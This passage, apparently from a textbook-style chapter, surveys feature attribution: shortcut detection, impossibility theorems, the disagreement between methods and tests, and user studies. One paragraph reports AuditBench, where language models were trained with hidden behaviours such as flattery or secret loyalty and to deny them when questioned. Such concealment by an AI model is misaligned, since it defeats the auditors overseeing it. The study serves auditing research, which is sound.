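The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has an exercise in which every training picture of a car has a white square in the corner and no picture of a cat does. On test pictures without the square, the peak of the Grad-CAM map still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time, and the peak of the saliency map 56%. Highlighting the empty corner may well be correct, because the network could be using the square's absence as evidence, as with the missing watermark on the "no cancer" X-rays. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a ResNet-18 also learned a planted patch, but Grad-CAM gave no sign of it on a misclassified picture that lacked the patch.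 This result comes from one picture, and the two networks may have learned different rules. Despite its favourable result, the textbook warns that such tools expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

Examining many attribution maps at once has led to at least one discovery. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes SpRAy, a method that groups similar maps and picks out unusual groups. It revealed that a network was recognising horses partly by photographers' watermarks, which no tester had planted. A person still had to look at the unusual group and decide that the network should not rely on watermarks to recognise horses.

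Grouping also helps with shortcuts that are rare or change position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) gives these as reasons why single maps miss them. Its method averages the scores within each segment of an image and collects the averages in a table. The method exposed reliance on a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) applies a related idea to ResNets and vision transformers. Some of its groups were small but contained a large share of the networks' errors, so an auditor could start with those.

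*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) comes closest to the case of retinal photographs. It argues that inspecting attribution maps assumes people can see the cue, but networks can predict sex from chest X-rays and brain scans using cues people cannot see. Its method ranks image regions by attribution across a whole dataset and uses correlations between the rankings to locate regions linked to an attribute such as sex. Users must still suspect that a particular attribute is involved, even though they don't need to see the cue.

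People who don't know what shortcut to look for may find it easier to answer a coarser question, such as which type of input drove a decision. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text, and measures how much of each decision comes from the image. A planted marker raised the image's share from 39.6% to 74.9%. At one setting, the method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. The test pools were small, with 10 or 15 inputs per group before filtering. A reader would also need to know that about 40% is normal to recognize 74.9% as suspicious.

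Researchers have also applied the blind design to other kinds of model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a contest, run with the European Space Agency, whose entrants had to reconstruct triggers hidden in 45 models that forecast time series. The entrants knew the length of the trigger and how the models would react, and they had a clean model for comparison. Few people have intuitions about such data, so the contest resembles the real problem more closely than tests that use photographs of forks.

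*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent played the user, questioning each model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

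Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped less, and only on some of the models. None of them was a feature attribution method, so the study does not directly replicate the earlier ones. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes ignored the evidence or could not separate it from noise. Cardozo and colleagues found much the same with people and attribution maps.

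### A score that fits opposite behaviours

Better users or clearer maps might solve some of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for certain questions no way of reading the scores can be relied on. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline.
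- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. The question is about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output would rise if one feature increased slightly.

Take a feature with the value 3 and a baseline of 0. If it is the only feature, a complete method has no choice about the score, which must be f(3) − f(0). Here are five models made of two straight lines that meet at x = 2:

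| Model | Output for x from 0 to 2 | Output for x above 2 | f(0) | f(3) | Score | If x rises slightly from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −x/2 | x − 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |
| B | x/2 | 3 − x | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| D | 2x − 5 | x − 3 | −5 | 0 | 5 | Output rises |
| E | 5 − 3x | x − 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 | Output rises |

A, B and C all behave differently but have the same score, and A, D and E all have different scores even though they are identical for every x above 2. Adding a second feature doesn't help, because linearity requires x to have the same score in the model A(x) + z as it had in A.

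Suppose a user who sees a score of 0 answers "rises" with probability p. The user is then right about model A with probability p and wrong about model B with the same probability. Changing p can't improve the user's overall accuracy, because the score doesn't distinguish the two models.

The theorem says that this is always possible. For any score and any behaviour within a chosen distance of the input, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with both. It follows that for any rule based only on the scores at one input,

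sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model has the alternative behaviour instead. Both are worst-case values over the models in question. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the rule cannot guarantee better results than guessing. This theorem applies even to a model with a single feature, unlike the one in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which concerns correlated features.

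### What the theorem leaves open

Model B's score of 0 correctly reflects that its output at 3 equals its output at the baseline, so the theorem does not show that the scores are wrong. The mistake is to infer from the score how the output responds to small changes near 3. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Model B is a counterexample to that inference.

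The theorem also does not cover every class of model. It applies only to models that can bend between the baseline and the input, as neural networks can. A user who knows that the model is a straight line can infer from a score of 5 at x = 3 that its slope is 5/3.

The plain gradient is not a complete method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its values at x = 3 are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, all correct. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds for small enough changes, but it can still fail over a wider range. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that the gradient gives no information about a model whose output changes in steps, because the slope is zero almost everywhere.

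A user could also compute scores at more than one input. At x = 3.5, model A's score is 0.5 and model B's is −0.5, which distinguishes the two models. In response to the theorem, *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that a SHAP value describes one point, whereas the questions concern a neighbourhood, and that SHAP values can be used to answer them for models that add up separate effects. This is a fair reply, but in this example the difference between a model's scores at the two inputs is f(3.5) − f(3), which the user could have found by running the model twice.

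Because a worst case may be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients. They proved that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of these curves. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews later work that found misleading SHAP scores in arbitrarily many models, including smooth ones whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit.

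They also tested ten networks trained on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

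In the image experiment, each feature was a single pixel, changed by at most 10% of its range. One pixel rarely has much effect on a network's output, so the poor result doesn't show that the same maps would fail to locate a watermark made of hundreds of pixels.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves anywhere within a range of width δ. Suppose also that the output can't change faster than L per unit. A bump that climbs to ε and comes back down must then be at least 2ε/L wide, which is a share 2ε/(Lδ) of the range. Testing n random points will detect it with probability

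1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report a change that isn't there. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, the share is 0.4, so five runs of the model detect the change 92% of the time.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Nobody could search a whole retinal photograph this way. But a handful of runs may be enough to test whether darkening the area around the optic disc by 5% changes the predicted sex, because that involves adjusting only one quantity.

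Altered inputs can be off-distribution, so it helps to check real ones too. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) checks training examples that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label contradicts it. Suppose exclamation marks usually go with positive reviews. If the classifier labels 40% of 200 negative reviews with exclamation marks as positive, but only 10% of 200 negative reviews without them, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reviews with exclamation marks may differ in other ways, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only as a screen before editing the text and testing the classifier again.

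Both procedures test for a signal that someone already suspects, so the suspicion has to come from another source. Attributions could suggest signals to test even if they are often wrong, because ruling out a false alarm takes only a few more runs of the model. Missing a real signal is more serious, since nobody will think to test for it.

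## Disagreement between attribution methods and between tests

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict, which the researchers called the disagreement problem.

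When attribution methods disagree, a data scientist who knows the subject can keep the attribution that makes sense. Someone explaining a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs has no intuition for which attribution is correct, so they have to work out why the methods disagree.

### How much methods disagree

Almost nobody in the interviews compared raw scores, because methods such as LIME and SHAP use different scales. The data scientists looked at which features came top, in what order and with what signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods score the same loan application like this:

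| | Income | Debt | Age | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5 | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| Method B | 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 |

Four of the measures use only the top k features, ranked by size without regard to sign. With k = 2, both methods pick income and debt:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two lists have in common: 2/2 = 1.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position. Income comes first for A and second for B, so the value is 0.
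- Sign agreement requires the same sign instead. Only income qualifies, which gives ½.
- Signed rank agreement requires both, so it is 0.

The other two measures use any set of features the user cares about, which here is all four. Rank correlation is 0.6. Pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, is four out of six.

The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. One of their networks used seven features to predict the ratings of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. On news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which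 scored whole segments of the picture, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of the higher agreement scores are little evidence that the methods agree. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71.

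On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, whereas the other two measure contributions. Slopes and contributions can rank features in opposite orders even when nothing has gone wrong, as with the model x₁ + 2x₂ in the section on sanity checks.

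Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose to rely on KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and on gradient times input 7.0% of the time. In 33% of cases their reason was that one method had better theory or a newer paper, in 32% that one attribution matched their intuition better, and in 23% that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, none of which involves checking the network.

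The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no idea how to resolve disagreements at work. The figure comes from 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. That is too few people to estimate how common each habit is, but the habits matter for unfamiliar tasks because a user without intuition can still pick the most popular method, and would pick the same one whatever the network did.

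### Different scores that are both right

Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of features. For the model x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 2.5), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give scores of 1 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂ when the baseline is zero. If the baseline is instead the average of the data, (0, 2), both methods give 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The first scores measure how much each feature adds to the output, while the second measure how much each feature moves the output away from its average.

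Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution methods for neural networks disagree mainly because they use different baselines, or reference points. They sort the methods into those that measure slopes, those with a built-in baseline (usually zero), those with a baseline that the user chooses, and those based on Shapley values, which compare a prediction with the average prediction.

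To test the argument, they trained networks on simulated tables in which they knew each feature's true effect, then correlated that effect with the feature's scores across 1,000 test examples. Scores from Shapley-based methods correlated strongly with the true effects, and so did those from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the average as the baseline. For continuous features, the slope methods' correlations were scattered around zero. But in another simulation, with ten useful features and ten useless ones, the slope methods separated them almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

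This only partly supports the argument. Correlation ignores any constant added to a feature's scores, and changing the baseline in a linear model adds such a constant. Two methods can therefore correlate perfectly on every feature and still rank the features of a single example differently, which is the disagreement users notice. The simulations also had no interactions or correlated features, so they could not have revealed disagreements caused by either.

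Interactions cause disagreement even when the baseline is the same. Let both features be 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. The model x₁ AND x₂ multiplies them, and x₁ OR x₂ outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Here are three ways of scoring the features:

| How the method scores a feature | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the baseline by itself | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley values) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
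| Remove it from the full input (occlusion) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

All six entries follow from their definitions. For the OR model, occlusion gives 0 and 0 because removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged. Shapley values give ½ and ½ because they divide the credit for an output that needs at least one of the two features. A user who saw these results might wrongly conclude that one of the methods was broken.

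The disagreement is also useful. AND and OR have the same Shapley values, but a user can tell them apart by comparing the top and bottom rows. If removing a feature has a larger effect than adding it alone, the feature depends on another feature. If removing it has a smaller effect, another feature can take its place. This comparison requires a few runs of the model and no knowledge of the subject.

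### What agreement proves

Attribution methods share many assumptions, so two methods can agree because they make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, agreement would be strong evidence that they were right, since with 20 features, two methods that had both failed completely would share a top feature only 5% of the time. But LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both fit a linear model to the outputs for partly masked copies of the input, and differ mainly in how much weight they give each copy. Their correlation of 0.90 on photographs is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Koenen and Wright point out that in networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, gradient times input and the basic form of relevance propagation give identical scores.

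Attribution methods that share a baseline can all miss the same feature. Suppose a retina network responds to a black patch near the optic disc. With a black baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion would all give the patch a score of zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. Agreement can also mislead readers when the methods are right about the model. In the earlier example, all six methods correctly credited a suppressor variable that the model used, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the variable carried information about the target.

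If two methods that handle interactions differently, such as occlusion and Shapley values, give a feature the same score, then the way of sharing credit probably doesn't matter for that feature. The baseline and any other assumptions the two methods share could still be wrong.

Some researchers have tried to produce agreement by changing the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to minimise

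(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

where the disagreement is between plain gradients and integrated gradients, and λ sets how much it counts. They measured it with correlations of both the scores and the ranks. On Californian housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which played no part in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. On data about electricity prices, the change cost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

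The researchers added random features to the data to check whether the networks had learned to make every method equally uninformative. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one random feature in its top five 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement, compared with over 98% for a random ranking. This is good evidence that the scores still contained information.

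Training for agreement, however, changes the network that the attributions describe. The two methods can agree because the network's slope stays the same from the baseline to the input, and Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed that their networks became more like linear models. Another technique made networks about as linear without improving agreement, so linearity doesn't fully explain the agreement. Still, if a network surpasses experts by combining features in ways they hadn't thought of, training for agreement may remove those combinations. It also doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a network already in use.

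### Looking for regions where methods agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) divide up the data rather than change the model. They identify two causes of disagreement that remain once users have decided whether to explain one prediction or the whole model. Methods may treat interactions differently, as in the AND and OR example, or they may treat correlated features differently when filling in missing values.

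Their example is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄. The feature x₁ averages 0, x₂ and x₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is 1. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, adding x₁ by itself, with the other features averaged over the data, has no effect, because x₂ is −1 as often as it is 1. Removing x₁ from the full input lowers the output by 3. But among examples where x₂ = 1, the first term is 3x₁, and both calculations give x₁ a score of 3.

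The methods disagree in a similar way on the correlated features. At x₄ = 1, a method that fills in x₃ from its overall distribution gives x₄ a score of 2. A method that accounts for the correlation gives about 2.76, because a high x₄ makes x₃ = 1 more likely. Among examples where x₃ = 1, the two methods agree because x₃ is already known.

GRANITE finds such regions automatically. It computes two kinds of attribution, tries many ways of splitting the data on one feature, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement within the two resulting regions. It then splits each region the same way until the regions become too small or too numerous. Herbinger and colleagues applied it to hourly bicycle rentals, using boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. On new data, one split reduced the disagreement about interactions to 26–42% of its original level. Three levels of splits,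 which create at most eight regions, reduced it to 3–6% and reduced the disagreement about correlated features to 2–16%. One of the most useful splits separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

Computing attributions within a region changes what the scores measure as well as their values. In the example, Shapley values for the whole dataset give x₁ and x₂ a score of 1.5 each. Among examples where x₂ = 1, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 0, because x₂ no longer varies. The influence of x₂ now appears only in the description of the region, so a user who reads only the scores will miss it. Among examples where x₃ = 1, the methods agree on a score of 0 for x₄ = 1, because 1 is the average value of x₄ there.

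GRANITE is most useful when a few sharp divisions explain the disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may need many regions, and they tested the method only on tabular data. Anyone can understand a region such as "working days", but a doctor would find a region defined by the brightness of one retinal pixel much less useful, even though it would be just as valid.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

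Everything so far has concerned different methods applied to one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers one method applied to many models trained on the same data. Its main theorem, from May 2026, is that no ranking of correlated features can have three properties at once:

- The ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do. (The theorem takes the scores as given, so this is a narrower idea than faithfulness to what the model does.)
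- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The theorem's one premise, which the paper calls the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, one trained model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. For the proof, suppose one lending model scores income higher than the debt ratio, and another does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income comes first for every model, including the one that scored the debt ratio higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

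The proof is valid, so the argument depends on its premise. The paper derives that premise for data in which swapping the two features changes nothing, provided that the training procedure doesn't favour either. Real features are seldom interchangeable. If income predicts repayment much better than the debt ratio does, every model may rank income first even though the two are correlated, and the theorem then doesn't apply to them. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to make the theorem apply, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it is.

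The problem is still common, and the paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also explains how they arise in boosted trees, which are built one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. If the first tree uses income, it also captures most of what the debt ratio could have contributed, so later trees are less likely to use the debt ratio. An idealised calculation for a correlation of 0.9 predicts that the feature used first gets 5.3 times the score of the other. In experiments, the trees used it only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on their depth, so the calculation gets the direction right but overestimates the size of the effect.

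The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their attribution scores, so that interchangeable features tie. For two features that differ, it takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models to keep the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to about 5%, where Δ is the average gap between their scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, this comes to 11 models.

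The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn, but may be wrong about any particular one. A bank that has to explain why its model rejected an applicant needs that model's scores, and the theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for that model. A scientist who wants to know which part of the retina differs between men and women should care a great deal if the ranking changes with every training run.

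### Tests that disagree

A natural way to choose between conflicting attributions is to test them, but the tests disagree too. Consider the model

s = 0.6(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.4x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1, with a baseline of zero. Suppose one attribution selects x₁ as the most important feature and another selects x₃. Keeping only x₁ leaves an output of 0.6, so its sufficiency is 0.4. Removing x₁ changes nothing, because x₂ takes over, so its comprehensiveness is 0. For x₃, sufficiency is 0.6 and comprehensiveness is 0.4.

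| Selection | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 0.4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

x₁ scores better on sufficiency, but x₃ scores better on comprehensiveness. The two tests also disagree about the best pair of features: x₁ and x₃ together reproduce the whole output, but removing x₁ and x₂ changes the output more than removing x₁ and x₃. A larger sample or a better way of filling in missing values could not resolve this conflict, because every number in the table is exact.

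Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a proof that also covers infidelity. This test uses the scores to predict how much the output will change when somebody alters the input, and averages the squared errors. In their model, removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions:

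| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The attribution with a perfect infidelity score is the one occlusion would return, and it ranks last on the other two tests.

### The case that the tests are unreliable

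Such examples show that good tests can disagree, but real tests may also disagree because they are bad. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that researchers calculated nominally identical tests in different ways, which could change the results significantly.

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire measures anything consistently. They asked whether a test ranked attribution methods in the same order on different images, whether its results for one method correlated with its results for another, and whether tests meant to measure the same thing agreed. They concluded that current tests were unreliable for the model they studied. *Inconsistency in Explanation Metrics*, a summary from DAIS, the British and American research programme behind the work, adds that different tests ranked the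 methods differently even on the same image, and that averages over all test images hid a lot of variation.

That variation matters because an average score describes the attribution method, while a user usually has to rely on a single map. Tomsett and colleagues stress this distinction. A method that does best on average over 10,000 retinal photographs may still give a poor map for a particular patient.

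Their results have more than one possible explanation. An attribution method may be better on some images than on others, in which case even an accurate test would rank the methods inconsistently across images. If two tests disagree about an image, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. The researchers say the causes will be hard to separate because each result depends on the model, the attribution method and the test. They advise using several tests and investigating the differences. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts the psychological approach and proposes a scheme for checking the reliability of new tests before people use them.

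### The case that faithfulness leaves the question open

Shanklin and colleagues think that most of the disagreement is about what to measure. They break each test into three components, which comprehensiveness can illustrate:

1. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. Here there is only one, the text without the selected words.
2. The assessment is the rule for what counts in the attribution's favour. Here it is a fall in the output.
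3. The aggregation is the way of combining the results, usually an average.

AOPC uses the same assessment and aggregation as comprehensiveness but makes more comparisons. Insertion also averages the results but changes both the comparisons and the assessment. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests in this form and sort them into three families. In the correspondence family, which includes infidelity, the scores should predict or track changes in the output. In the dependence family, which includes comprehensiveness and AOPC, disturbing the top features should change the output. The family of retained support and invariance includes tests where keeping the top features should keep the output high, such as sufficiency and insertion, and tests where disturbing the other features should leave the output unchanged. Tests such as ROAR don't fit the scheme because they retrain the model.

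Their argument for multiple tests runs as follows:

1. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate.
2. The same list of scores can support several claims: that the model needs the top features, that those features are enough, or that each score predicts the effect of a change.
3. The general requirement to reflect what the model does applies equally to all of these claims.
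4. People therefore have to choose the claim on other grounds, such as what they want to use the attribution for.

Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness "incompletely specified" for this reason. They don't conclude that any test is acceptable, because an attribution is faithful to a definite degree once someone has chosen the claim, the comparisons and the aggregation.

### Why was the loan refused?

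Their main example comes from American law, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values. The method compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, divides the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

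Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this procedure the law and its purposes can justify, starting with the reference applicant. The notice must explain why the bank refused a person rather than approving them, and it is meant to help people see where they fell short. Official guidance gives the example of comparing refused applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. These points favour a reference applicant close to the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

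Interactions between features are a harder case. Suppose that a short credit history and a high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

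With the same numbers, the two removal tests would favor different notices. The bank's notice, which lists late payments and inquiries, would do best on sufficiency, because keeping only those two factors preserves 5.5 of the extra risk, the most that any two can preserve. A notice listing late payments and credit use would do better on comprehensiveness, because correcting those two would remove 7 of the extra risk, while correcting the bank's two would remove 5.5. Comprehensiveness is the more useful test for an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

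But Shanklin and colleagues don't recommend ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* factor was bad, and both were, correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't resolve how to treat interactions.

This approach suits unfamiliar tasks because choosing between the tests required knowing what the notice was for, but didn't require any expectation about which factors the model would use. A doctor who doesn't know which part of the retina matters can still say whether the aim is to find a region that is enough to identify sex or one that the network can't identify sex without.

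### When a test is simply bad

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they define different quantities, rather than because of measurement error. One of their reasons is that their scheme reproduces each test exactly. This is weak evidence, because one could also write an exact formula for a broken thermometer. The formula describes what an instrument computes, which may differ from what its designers wanted to measure.

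Several results from earlier sections suggest that some tests are faulty. In Rong and colleagues' experiment, changing only what replaced the removed pixels made two unrelated rankings much more similar. Zheng and colleagues found removal tests that gave noisier maps better scores, though it is hard to think of a purpose for which a noisier map would be better. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau's group, which concluded that some tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

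They allow for some of this, noting that unfamiliar inputs can distort a test and that the choice of filling may be part of the question in one setting and a technical detail in another. For example, the reference person is part of an applicant's question, but whether the tester covers the optic disc with grey or with a blur should make no difference to someone who wants to know whether a network uses the disc.

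That suggests a way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. A tester can repeat each test while varying only details that nobody cares about, such as the random seed or the filling. If a test's ranking of attributions changes, the test is measuring those details. If each test's ranking stays the same but the tests still disagree, they probably measure different things. The example with x₁, x₂ and x₃ had no such details to vary, so the disagreement came entirely from differences in what was being measured.

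### Diagnosing a disagreement

Someone faced with conflicting attributions or conflicting tests can work through the following steps:

1. Write down the question as a change to the input: what to remove, what to keep, and what to compare with.
2. Run each attribution method again with a new random seed. LIME and KernelSHAP depend on random samples, and a method that disagrees with itself needs more of them.
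3. Make the methods explain the same output, use the same features and start from the same baseline. Sarpong and Commey list five choices to compare: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference point, the path from reference to input, the way of altering the input, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Changing one at a time shows which of them causes the disagreement.
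4. Run the model without each disputed feature, without all of them, and with each one added to the baseline alone. The results will show whether the features need each other or can replace each other.
5. If tests disagree, repeat them with another filling, and include a random ranking for comparison.
6. If the attribution is supposed to reveal something about the data, retrain the model several times and see whether the ranking survives.

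Suppose Shapley values highlight both the optic disc and the blood vessels in a retinal photograph, while occlusion highlights neither, and both methods use the same baseline. The network gives a 95% probability that the patient is male. Covering either the disc or the vessels alone lowers this to 94%, and covering both lowers it to 55%. If covering equally large areas elsewhere has little effect, the network can probably use either the disc or the vessels, and both maps are right. If the probability had stayed at 94% with both covered, either the network can use another region in place of both or the Shapley map is wrong, and the next step would be to cover more of the photograph.

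## Whether correct attributions help people without intuition

Even if every test favours the same map of a retinal photograph, and the map correctly highlights the optic disc, a doctor who studies it still can't predict whether the network will classify the next patient as male or female. The map shows which region matters, but not how the region's appearance determines the prediction. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the more extreme example of a list of all the network's weights, which is a perfectly accurate explanation but far too complex for anyone to learn from.

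### Predicting the model's answers

Forward simulation tests whether people have learned such a rule. Participants study some of a model's decisions, usually with explanations, and then predict its decisions on new inputs. If people who saw attributions predict better than people who saw none, the attributions probably taught them something about the model.

The test works badly when people can do the task themselves. If a network names the animal correctly in 95% of photographs, a participant who recognises every animal can predict 95% of its answers without using the maps. Researchers often choose test pictures so that the network is wrong on half of them, which lowers that participant's score to 50%. But participants can still see the pictures, and may be able to guess from them alone which ones a network would get wrong.

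The position of a highlight can also reveal the model's output, just as the position of removed features can when testers retrain a model. If a method highlighted the first word of every review that the model classifies as positive and the second word of every other review, participants who saw the highlights during the test would soon predict the model's output perfectly. Colin and colleagues therefore show attribution maps only while participants are learning.

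### A task with nothing to recognise

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems. Each input was a line of 200 points made from random steps. They added a peak for class A or a valley for class B in a 30-point window somewhere along the line. The random steps produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed help to tell which one determined the class. A heatmap marked the window. The window's position was unrelated to the class, so the heatmap could stay visible during the test without giving away the answer, and participants had to look at the shape of the line beneath it.

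There was no trained network. The "AI" always answered A for an added peak and B for an added valley, so the researchers knew the correct attribution exactly and could make it worse by measured amounts. They slid the marked window sideways until only 85, 70 or 55% of it covered the true one. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of one quality only. They predicted the class of 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then of 20 more without feedback. These are the results for the second 20:

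| Overlap with the true window | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The drop in accuracy between 85% and 70% overlap was statistically significant. Between 70% and 55% overlap, the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points (two extra mistakes in 20) or more.

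With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Guessing would produce a score that high about once in 170 attempts. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Correct heatmaps therefore seem to have increased the number of people who caught on, rather than helping everyone a little, which the average scores don't show.

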